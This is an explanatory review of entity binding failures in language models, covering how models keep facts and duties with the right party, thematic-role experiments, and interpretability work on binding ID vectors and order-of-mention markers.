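# Entity binding failures in language models that reason about several parties

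## What it means to bind facts to the right party

People use language models to summarise contracts, answer questions about medical records and handle correspondence. Most of these documents involve several parties, meaning people or organisations, and a useful answer has to keep each fact, action and duty with the party it belongs to. Researchers call the link between a party and its facts a binding. They also use the word for the link between an object and its properties, and "entity" covers both parties and objects. A binding error is an answer that attaches a fact from the text to the wrong entity.

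*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a nearly minimal example. Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. To answer correctly, the model must know the capitals and also link Bob to Thailand. That link holds only in this passage, so the model cannot have learned it in training and has to form it while reading.

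### A van, three parties and four kinds of error

A slightly longer passage has enough in it to go wrong in several ways:

> Vega lends a van to Ortiz, who lets Lund drive it. Lund hits a gate. Vega must insure the van, and Ortiz must repair it.

The correct bindings are these:

- Vega lent the van and must insure it.
- Ortiz borrowed the van, let Lund drive it and must repair it.
- Lund drove the van and hit the gate.

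That makes seven bindings in 25 words. The simplest error is a swap, as in "Ortiz must insure the van, and Vega must repair it", where both duties are real but each is assigned to the wrong party. A merger combines two parties into one, as in "Ortiz borrowed the van and drove it into a gate", which omits Lund and attributes Lund's accident to Ortiz.

A model can also keep an outdated fact. The van changes hands twice, so a model that answers "Vega" when asked who had it when it hit the gate is repeating something that was true only before the loan. A model could make the same error if an amendment moved the repair duty from Ortiz to Lund. Finally, a model can tie a mention to the wrong person. Suppose the passage continued, "The borrower must notify the insurer." The borrower is Ortiz, but Lund also had use of the van, and a model that takes "the borrower" to mean Lund will assign Ortiz's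 duty to Lund.

More than one of these causes can produce the same wrong sentence. "Ortiz hit the gate" might come from merging Ortiz with Lund, or from misreading who had "it" at the time. Researchers often cannot tell which from the output alone, which is a large part of why they look inside the models.

Other errors resemble these but need different remedies. In a summary, the model may invent a fact, such as that Lund was speeding, or omit one, such as Ortiz's duty to repair. It may also report correctly that Ortiz let Lund drive but misjudge whether that permission makes Ortiz liable for the gate, which is a legal error about the right party. Similarly, a medical answer may attribute a symptom to the right patient but draw the wrong diagnosis from it.

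People who grade machine-written summaries already make part of this distinction. FRANK, a benchmark used in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025), has separate labels for a statement about the wrong entity, a pronoun with the wrong antecedent, and information that the article never contained. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for grading summaries of conversations, includes "speaker misattribution" and "wrong linking", which is when a summary joins items from the conversation that do not belong together.

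How common binding errors are depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) counted unfaithful statements in summaries of whole books and attributed 95% to invention and 5% to misuse of material from the book. Entity errors made up 45% of that 5%, or about one in forty-five of all the errors. Binding errors are a bigger problem when a task has many similar targets. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave agents, meaning models that can send emails or edit records, 60 tasks with confusable targets, such as an instruction to email "Alex" when there are several. Across five underlying models, the agents never chose the wrong tool, but those set up to act without first identifying the target acted on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Neither study gives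 a general rate, since the first measured a share of errors and the second a share of runs on tasks chosen to be hard.

### Why checking facts one by one misses them

The crudest check on an answer tests whether its words occur in the source. The swapped sentence about Vega and Ortiz passes because it contains exactly the same words as the original. A better check splits the answer into single claims and tests each one against the source. This would catch the swap, since nothing in the passage gives Ortiz a duty to insure. It fails when two parties share a name, or when splitting the answer leaves it unclear which party a claim is about.

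*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows that a text can combine facts about different people and still score perfectly on FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of claims that a reference source supports. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, wrote a biography of a "Dick Hanley" who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a figure in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography scores 100%, although the man it describes never existed.

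The corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that an ordinary reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who best fits the group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. A biography that blended three men called John Hemming scored 100% on the original measure and 71% on D-FActScore. In human grading, the corrected scores for two open models were 8% to 16% below the originals. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) kept people apart much better. Newer models may well do better still, but the flaw in the original scoring does not depend on the model. Any check that ignores which person a fact belongs to will pass a biography that combines true facts about different people.

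One can also repair the claims themselves. A claim that identifies its subject only as "Charles Osgood" cannot be checked, because more than one person has that name. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes a method in which GPT-4 Turbo looks for other people with the same name and, if it can name any, adds a profession or birth year to the claim. This works only if the model picks the right Osgood when it adds the detail, which is itself a binding task.

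### Why binding is hard

A system that records only which features are present stores "red, blue, square, circle" both for a red square next to a blue circle and for a blue square next to a red circle. Any system that reuses its features for many objects faces this problem, and features are useful because they can be reused. The passage about the van has the same structure, since Vega, Ortiz, "insures" and "repairs" are all present regardless of who has which duty.

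*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this using two lists of ones and zeros that describe a scene. The feature code F records which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records which whole objects do. If the possible objects are listed in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, then a scene with a red square and a blue circle has O = (1, 0, 0, 1), and a scene with a blue square and a red circle has O = (0, 1, 1, 0). Both scenes have F = (1, 1, 1, 1), so F can be worked out from O, but O cannot always be worked out from F.

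Binding information is then I(O; Z), the number of bits by which a model's internal representation Z reduces uncertainty about O. Huang and colleagues condition on F to remove what the features alone explain, which gives I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z). If only these two pictures can occur, with equal probability, the features carry no information and perfect binding provides exactly one bit.

They applied the measure to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. The full set of patch vectors held almost all of the binding information, but the single vector that summarises the whole image held less than half. A network can therefore store bindings across many vectors and still lose much of this information when it compresses them into one.

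Frank Rosenblatt pointed out a simple form of the binding problem in neural networks in 1961, and neuroscientists have argued about the problem since the 1970s, according to *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020). In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used it as part of their argument against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Suppose a network stores the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient, where the agent does the action and the patient undergoes it. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary produces the same set.

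One could give the network richer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that it would then need about as many features as a language has sentences, and they cited an estimate that English has as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. They thought the network could avoid this only if the features had a grammar of their own, which would concede the argument to the older, symbol-based theory of mind.

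Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represents each role and each filler as a vector, multiplies every element of a role's vector by every element of its filler's vector, and adds up the resulting grids. Suppose Vega is (1, 0) and Ortiz is (0, 1), while the insurer's role is (1, 0) and the repairer's is (0, 1). Adding the four vectors gives (2, 2) whoever has which role. With products, the correct reading, in which Vega is the insurer and Ortiz the repairer, gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the swapped reading gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the correct grid by the insurer's vector returns Vega. If the two role vectors overlap, the same multiplication returns Vega with some Ortiz mixed in, so similar roles could lead to confusion.

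Smolensky's construction shows that a network of this kind can hold more than a bag of features. It was harder to tell whether the construction explains human thought without rebuilding the symbol system underneath, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still found it generally unclear whether his or rival models had met that challenge. Nobody designs a language model's bindings by hand, so whether language models can bind facts is an empirical question. In 2020 Greff and colleagues held that existing networks could not bind information flexibly. Three years later Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large model they examined in two open families, Pythia and LLaMA, marks matching entities and attributes with what they call binding ID vectors. The general claim that networks cannot bind information no longer holds, though language models still make binding errors.

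### What errors on images reveal

The errors may be a by-product of something useful. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models found a green circle among up to 50 red circles without a mistake. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy fell steeply as the number of items grew. People who must answer at a glance show the same weakness, and sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

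Another of the paper's tests asked models to describe every object in a scene. Errors rose with the number of "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* infers from these errors that models must build objects out of shared parts, because a model with a separate code for every combination of colour and shape would have nothing to mix up. Shared parts also let models apply a lesson about red triangles to other red things.

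The errors support that conclusion because they are concentrated where objects share features. Errors alone would not be enough, since a blurred image could also cause them in a model with dedicated codes. But the 2024 experiments mostly used commercial models whose internals the researchers could not inspect. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. If the model builds objects from shared parts, its representations of a red T and a red L should be moderately alike; if it has a dedicated code for each object, they should be no more alike than those of any other two objects. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the shared-parts pattern and at 0.63 with the dedicated-code pattern. During search, the model's attention also went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with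 the target.

The argument has held up in direct tests on small open models, but nobody has tested the commercial models of 2026 this way. The argument is also compatible with models having working binding mechanisms. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models index objects by their position in space, and traced binding errors to failures of that index. When Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to point at objects one at a time, the binding errors disappeared.

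### Looking inside a model

In text, unlike in a picture, words come in order and each has its own position. A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum", so a surname may also take up several.

For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory, because every layer can read the stream and adds to it instead of overwriting it.

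Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head selects relevant earlier tokens, copies part of what their streams hold and adds it to the stream at the current token. Because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, the stream at the first "Ortiz" cannot include the duty that comes three sentences later, although the model can use everything before the word "repair" when it reaches that word.

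A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from these vectors, such as who must repair the van. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) explains that if a linear probe is highly accurate, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form. The model may still not use that information, and in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to think carefully about what they conclude from its presence alone.

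Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. Lincroft and colleagues run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the vector at one layer and token, and put it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector held enough information to change it. Feng and Steinhardt test bindings the same way. They replace the vectors for one country with those from another passage, then ask about each person in turn to see which answer changes.

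A score on any of these tests means little without the score expected from guessing. Suppose a text has K parties with one fact each, and the question is about a party chosen at random. A model that can identify the facts in the text but not whose they are will be right 1/K of the time. Always giving the last fact has the same expected accuracy, because the question is about that fact's owner 1/K of the time. An accuracy of 60% is therefore only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing with two parties, but far better than the 12.5% expected with eight.

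*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses this baseline on 16 open models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt pairs eight entities with eight obligations, so 1/K is 0.125. A blind guess from the full list of 25 possible answers would be right only 4% of the time. If 4% were the baseline, a model that could identify the eight obligations in the prompt but only guess among them would score three times better than chance. A further control keeps the pairs the same and changes only the entity in the question. A probe that reads the binding then changes its answer to match the new entity, while one that reads presence or recency stays at 1/K.

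They also draw new pairs for every trial, which isn't possible with real documents. With a real document, a model could guess that Vega insures the van because lenders often do, and score above 1/K without binding any facts to parties. Scores well below 1/K are also informative. A model that swapped Vega's and Ortiz's duties every time would score zero, and it could do so reliably only if it had kept track of which duty was whose.

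## Working out who did what to whom in a sentence

To keep facts and duties with the right party, a model first has to work out who did what to whom within a single clause. In "Vega sued Ortiz", Vega is the agent, who acts, and Ortiz is the patient, who undergoes the action. Linguists call these thematic roles, and they differ from the grammatical roles of subject and object. In "Vega was sued by Ortiz", Vega is still the subject, but Ortiz is the agent. A model that always treated the first-named party as the agent would read active sentences correctly but reverse the roles in passive ones.

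Readers can often work out the roles without the grammar. Anyone who sees the words "boy", "ball" and "kicked", in any order, knows that the boy kicked the ball. A fair test therefore needs reversible sentences, in which either party could equally well be the agent. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same words and are about equally plausible, so only the grammar shows who saved whom. Contracts contain many such verbs, since either of two companies may pay, sue or indemnify the other.

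### Early evidence from unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared the probabilities a model assigns to a sentence before and after the agent and patient swap places. The revised version covers five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), all trained only to predict words. When one participant was an object, as in "The teacher bought the laptop", the models gave the sensible version the higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both were people or animals, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", they did so in only 74% to 84%, while human ratings were higher for the sensible version in 95%. MPT, the largest of the five with 30 billion parameters, reached the 84%.

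The models did about as well on passive versions of the same sentences, so they were not relying on word order alone. The lower scores are hard to interpret, because a model may get the roles right but only weakly reflect that nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies. People saw less difference there too. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap, their ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 0.78 for pairs with an object and 0.38 for pairs without one. Kauf and colleagues also included 134 reversible pairs, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback and the reverse. The models correctly gave both versions similar probabilities, so comparing probabilities cannot show whether a model has understood a reversible sentence.

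### Form outweighs roles in the sentence vector

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked at internal representations instead. They wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and altered each in four ways:

| Altered sentence | Roles | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive |
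| The author saved the lawyer | swapped | active |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | swapped | passive |

The key comparison is between the two sentences that keep the words of the base sentence, "The lawyer saved the author." A model should represent the base sentence as closer to "The author was saved by the lawyer" if its representation mainly reflects who did what, and closer to "The author saved the lawyer" if it mainly reflects form.

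Denning and colleagues tested BERT and GPT-2, which have a little over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. For each sentence they took the vector at the final full stop, or at a special summary token in BERT, and measured cosine similarity, which is how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In all four models, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the base sentence than the passive with the same meaning was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where it still held for an estimated 77% to 91% of the sentence sets.

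People showed the opposite pattern. About 120 participants rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100, with filler pairs mixed in to hide the purpose. They rated the passive and the near-synonym "The attorney rescued the writer" as equally close to the base. They rated the sentence with swapped roles as no closer than the one in which everything had changed. In the models' vectors, both sentences that reused the original words were closer to the base than the near-synonym was, so exact wording probably mattered a lot too.

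A feature can be encoded in a vector but carry too little weight to change cosine similarity much. Suppose a vector has ten entries, each 1 or −1, with seven encoding the words, two encoding whether the sentence is active or passive, and one encoding who the agent is. Making the sentence passive flips two entries and gives a similarity of 0.6 to the original, while swapping the roles flips one and gives 0.8. The sentence with swapped roles is therefore closer to the original, even though a probe that read only the last entry would identify the agent correctly every time.

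In Experiment 2, Denning and colleagues looked for this kind of information by training a linear classifier to tell whether two sentences assigned the same roles. With only simple actives and passives, the classifier could have succeeded from the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", so they used twelve structures, ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each structure appeared with both role assignments in 50 sets, which made 1,200 sentences. They trained the classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

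Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and most layers of most models scored below 60%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures in the test, and it did no better than chance in nearly 35% of the rounds. What the classifier learned did not transfer reliably to new sentence forms. Larger models did no better, although Llama 2 has about sixty times as many parameters as GPT-2.

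Denning and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same kind of classifier on the attention weights of BERT's 144 heads. Several heads did well. The best reached 79% overall and 78% on the pairs whose structures differed most, where the GPT-2 layer had reached 54%. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most of the structures, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. This analysis was possible only on BERT, because the other three models cannot attend to later words.

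The human benchmark was the 70.3% of participants who rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles. The head's 79% does not show that BERT is better than people at this, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled pairs and nobody had told the participants to think about roles.

### Why a weak vector need not mean a wrong answer

Denning and colleagues deliberately avoided asking the models questions, because a model may fail a question by misunderstanding it or pass by using a shortcut. The experiments therefore do not show whether a model whose sentence vector barely reflects the roles would also name the wrong party when asked.

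It probably would not in many cases, because a model that answers "Who saved the author?" does not depend on the vector at the full stop. Its attention heads can copy the information needed for the answer from the earlier vectors at "saved", "by" and "lawyer". In Huang and colleagues' image models, too, the summary vector lost binding information that the other vectors held.

The single vector matters much more in search, where many systems turn each sentence into one vector and return those most similar to the query. A search for lawsuits by landlords against tenants could therefore also return lawsuits by tenants against landlords. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested models that produce such vectors and found that they made errors on role swaps in about 21% of cases. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) counts swaps of subject and object among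 the near misses that a system must reject when it needs an exact match in meaning. As its title states, training for that sensitivity makes the search generalise less well.

Denning and colleagues also left out models further trained on human feedback, which include nearly every model people use, and tested only models from 2023 or earlier. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found role information in models of 0.4 to 57 million parameters trained only on ordinary text. Disabling the neurons that responded to agents harmed the smaller models but improved the larger ones. If the effect of these neurons changes that much among tiny models, the layout of roles in BERT is a poor guide to a model thousands of times its size.

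Small models may also learn which noun fills which role partly verb by verb. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences. The subjects were always white things and the objects always red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. People then placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones. All the models, which had at most 2.8 billion parameters, did worse on the passives. They succeeded on passives only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, as people and beverages suggest drinking. But the models learned the verb through extra training, and a larger model given "blorked" in a prompt might do better.

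### What models answer

The most direct test of reversible sentences on recent models is a by-product of research on images. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, used pictures of two people, one in red and one in blue, along with sentences about them in six languages. In one part of the test the models worked from the sentence alone and had to choose which person was acting. When an English passive named the patient first, as in "Blue is pushed by red", the results varied widely among open models:

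| Model | Correct on English passives |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B | 100% |

Each score rests on only 22 or 24 sentences, and MiniCPM's is not quite comparable because an inconsistent pair of answers counted as wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B's 17% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually have taken the first-named person to be the agent. The same model made no mistakes when the patient came first in Japanese, Turkish or Korean. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was perfect in five languages but scored 36% in German. These models can assign roles, but some misread particular constructions. Three versions of GPT-5.6, the newest model in any of these experiments, generally scored high, with some variation between languages.

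A wrong answer does not prove that a model has the roles wrong. InternVL3.5-8B identified the agent in 99% of the pictures and in every Japanese sentence that put the patient first. When Abtahi and Maksud asked it whether such a sentence matched a picture, it was right only 54.5% of the time, because it accepted 99% of the matching pairs and also 90% of the mismatched ones. Setting a stricter threshold for "yes" raised its accuracy to 88%, so much of the failure came from a bias toward answering "yes".

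Roles are harder to get right when the grammar conflicts with common sense. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) used sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asked whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. They kept only the models and sentence types that did well under normal conditions. Then they scattered addition problems among the words and told the models either to ignore them or to solve them as well.

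GPT-4o misread more of the implausible sentences when it also had to do the sums. It was especially prone to errors on sentences that seem sensible once the small words are dropped, leaving something like "bartender blend cocktail". GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 got worse when sums were present, even if they didn't have to solve them. The accuracy of the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini fell slightly but stayed close to 100%. In a human comparison with 14 usable participants, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences also widened, from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

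Nested clauses have a similar effect. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compared plausible sentences like "The cat that the dog chased meowed" with implausible ones like "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together correctly answered 75% of the questions about who did something to whom when the sentence was plausible and 60% when it wasn't. The easiest questions asked who acted and what they did. With one nested clause, Claude got 99% of these right for plausible sentences and 95% for implausible ones. With six, far more than anyone writes, it got 81% and 43%. Letting it reason first raised those last two scores to 95% and 92%.

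*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models on questions about sentences. GPT-5 and o3 got 98% right when asked, for example, whom the student liked in sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People got 32% right, but they saw the words one at a time, for less than half a second each, and could not look back.

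The two models differed more on "The chef hired last month worked overtime", which is easy to misread as saying that the chef hired someone. When asked whether the chef had hired someone, o3 was right 95% of the time on sentences of this type. GPT-5 was right 65% of the time at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, so it can work out the right role from the grammar but does not always do so when it reasons briefly.

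## How a model marks which attribute belongs to which entity

Once a model has worked out from a clause that Ortiz must repair the van, it has to keep that duty linked to Ortiz until a question comes, perhaps many sentences later. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models do this by adding matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to an entity and its attribute, and later finding the attribute by its tag. The tag carries no information about the entity or the attribute.

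### How the tags work

Take only the last sentence of the van passage, "Vega must insure the van, and Ortiz must repair it." On this account, the model does the following:

1. It gives the first pair tag 0 and the second pair tag 1.
2. At "Vega" it stores the name and tag 0, and at "Ortiz" the name and tag 1.
3. At "insure" it stores the duty and tag 0, and at "repair" the duty and tag 1.
4. When a question asks what Ortiz must do, it finds the tag that goes with Ortiz and retrieves the duty that has the same tag.

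Feng and Steinhardt write the storage steps as two binding functions, one for entities and one for attributes:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the entity, a is the attribute and k is the number of the pair. The vector f_E(e) represents the entity, b_E(k) represents its tag, and the model adds the two. The residual stream at "Ortiz" holds f_E(Ortiz) + b_E(1), and the stream at "repair" holds f_A(repair) + b_A(1). The tag vectors b_E(1) and b_A(1) can differ, as long as the model can match them as a pair.

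Smolensky had to multiply his role and filler vectors because a plain sum doesn't preserve which filler has which role. Addition is enough in a language model because the model keeps a separate vector for each token and never has to merge them into one total.

Tags also let a model bind a name to a duty that comes later in the text. The stream at "Ortiz" cannot contain that duty, but *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can hold an address that the model later links to the duty. A probe that finds no duty at "Ortiz" is therefore not evidence that the model failed to bind the duty to Ortiz.

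### Swapping vectors between passages

Most of the tests used LLaMA-30b, an open model from 2023, and passages such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Every name and country was a single token.

Suppose a second passage begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Japan. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors for a country in one passage with those from another, such as "France" with "Japan", the likely answer for Alice became Tokyo, while the answer for Bob stayed Bangkok. Replacing a name also worked, but they had to replace the vectors at the next token too, because these held some of the binding information. When they replaced both Alice and France with Carol and Japan, the likely answer for Carol was Tokyo, and all the answers for Alice were about equally likely.

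This property, called factorizability, means that one can replace an entity or attribute at its own token without disturbing the other bindings. It is evidence against the most obvious alternative, that the model stores the owner's name in the attribute's vector. If the vector at "Japan" had included Carol's name, moving it into a passage about Alice and Bob would have left no country bound to Alice.

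But "Japan" and "France" both came first in their passages, so the model might have matched the first country to the first name by position. The second test, for position independence, checked for this. LLaMA applies position only when its attention heads compare tokens, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position in the text without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the countries. If the model matched by position, its answers should have switched.

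Moving the names had almost no effect. Moving the countries had a small effect, because a country moved later in the text became a more likely answer to both questions. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later answers and correct for it in their accuracy measure by subtracting each answer's median log-probability across questions. Their accuracies therefore measure how well the model separates the pairs, and its uncorrected answers could be less accurate.

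### Exchanging the tags in the van example

A more direct test changes only the tags. Researchers cannot observe a tag on its own, but they can estimate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the second attribute over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first attribute. The countries' contributions cancel out, leaving Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0).

In the van example, one would add this difference to the stream at "insure":

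f_A(insure) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(insure) + b_A(1)

Subtracting it at "repair" leaves f_A(repair) + b_A(0). The words of the passage are the same, but "insure" now has Ortiz's tag and "repair" has Vega's. If the account is right, the model should answer that Vega must repair the van. Swapping the parties' tags instead should have the same effect, and swapping both sets should restore the correct answer.

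The table shows these predictions, along with the accuracy that Feng and Steinhardt measured when they made the same exchanges with people and countries:

| Tags exchanged | Vega | insure | Ortiz | repair | Predicted duty for Vega | Accuracy with people and countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | insure | 99–100% |
| Attributes only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | repair | 0–3% |
| Entities only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | repair | 0–1% |
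| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | insure | 97–99% |

Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the direction of the change matters. The accuracies near zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing, mean the model consistently gave the other person's city.

Mismatched tags could therefore cause swapped duties. The experiment does not show how often they do, because the researchers created the mismatch themselves.

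Exchanging the tags also affects later reasoning. In a harder task, the prompt stated which country Elizabeth lived in and that the person living in Paris liked tan, and LLaMA-65b had to name the colour Elizabeth liked. It was right 73% to 79% of the time. Exchanging one set of tags lowered this to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71% to 77%. The account also held for facts with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", where exchanging one set of tags reduced accuracy to 3% or less.

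### Tags that are close together, and tags from other tasks

Feng and Steinhardt tested which vectors can serve as tags in LLaMA-13b. They first removed the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave the pairs new tags, made by mixing real tag differences in various proportions. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the new tags were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for mixtures well outside the range of the original tags.

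Tags therefore behave like points in a continuous space, and the model tells them apart by distance. This suggests that a model could also confuse Vega with Ortiz by giving them tags that are too close together, even if their names and duties are distinct.

Feng and Steinhardt guessed that some attention heads measure this distance. A head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier one, and the result determines what it reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that these vectors contain information about the order of entities and about which entity the question names. This fits the guess but also suggests that the heads compare more than order.

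Tags also work outside the task they come from. With three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33%, Feng and Steinhardt removed the model's tags and put in tags from other tasks:

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All the names listed before all the countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
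| Random vectors | 31% |

The scores in the first two rows are nearly equal, so the tags do not depend on a name and its country being in the same clause. Biographies may score low because each was about a sentence long, while the method changes the vectors at a single attribute token. Duties in contracts and symptoms in medical notes also tend to take several words, so this limitation matters for real documents.

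Exchanging tags worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models than in smaller ones, but it did not work for every format. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, a list of lettered options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They replaced the vectors at the end of each option (for "Negative", those for "ative" and the space after it) with vectors from a list with the letters swapped. This almost completely changed which letter the model gave.

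The options came in the same order in both lists, so their tags should have been the same and the replacement should have had no effect. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the model had written the letter directly into the option's vector. In the countries task, factorizability is evidence against this kind of direct link, so models have at least two ways to bind, and a text's layout can affect which one they use.

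### What order of mention adds

The tags in the van example are numbered 0 and 1, but the model needs its own way to tell tags apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it largely uses the order in which the text mentions the entities. Their passages placed seven objects in seven boxes. One passage included coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Box Z contains the".

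Researchers collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question from 1,000 samples and applied principal component analysis to them. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the vectors lay along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned, regardless of the boxes' letters.

Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. The model answered "stone" instead of "coffee" after one step and "map" after two. In this passage the next four steps gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat", so it repeated the third object and skipped the fourth, a coat. Their explanation is that each place in the order occupies a range on a continuous scale, and a fixed step can stay within a range or jump over one. The same edits worked in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

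Order of mention is different from position in the text, so this does not contradict position independence. When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the passage, every later token moved but the order of the boxes stayed the same. The boxes' coordinates on the new direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. The timing also differs, because Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors after the model had tagged them, whereas order matters when the model forms the tags.

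Dai and colleagues' finding refines the tag account more than it competes with it. In both accounts, the model links entities to attributes through a marker that is independent of their content, and the finding identifies much of what the marker encodes. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also describes their result as sharpening the earlier one.

When each box holds one object, the third box goes with the third object, so a binding tag cannot be distinguished from a place in the order. Dai and colleagues therefore also used passages in which one box held several objects. Boxes still tended to be closer to their own contents than to other objects along the order direction. But the order signal remained strong even when a passage mentioned a box and an object without putting one in the other, so a model can record the order of two things without binding them. The experiments examined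 only the vectors in the question, so they do not show how the model forms the marker while reading the passage.

Newer models could track an entity by the order of its name or of the fact it belongs to. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on such passages. After a question about someone like Carol, the model's vector was closer to the typical vector for the second fact than to the one for the third in 96% to 99% of cases.

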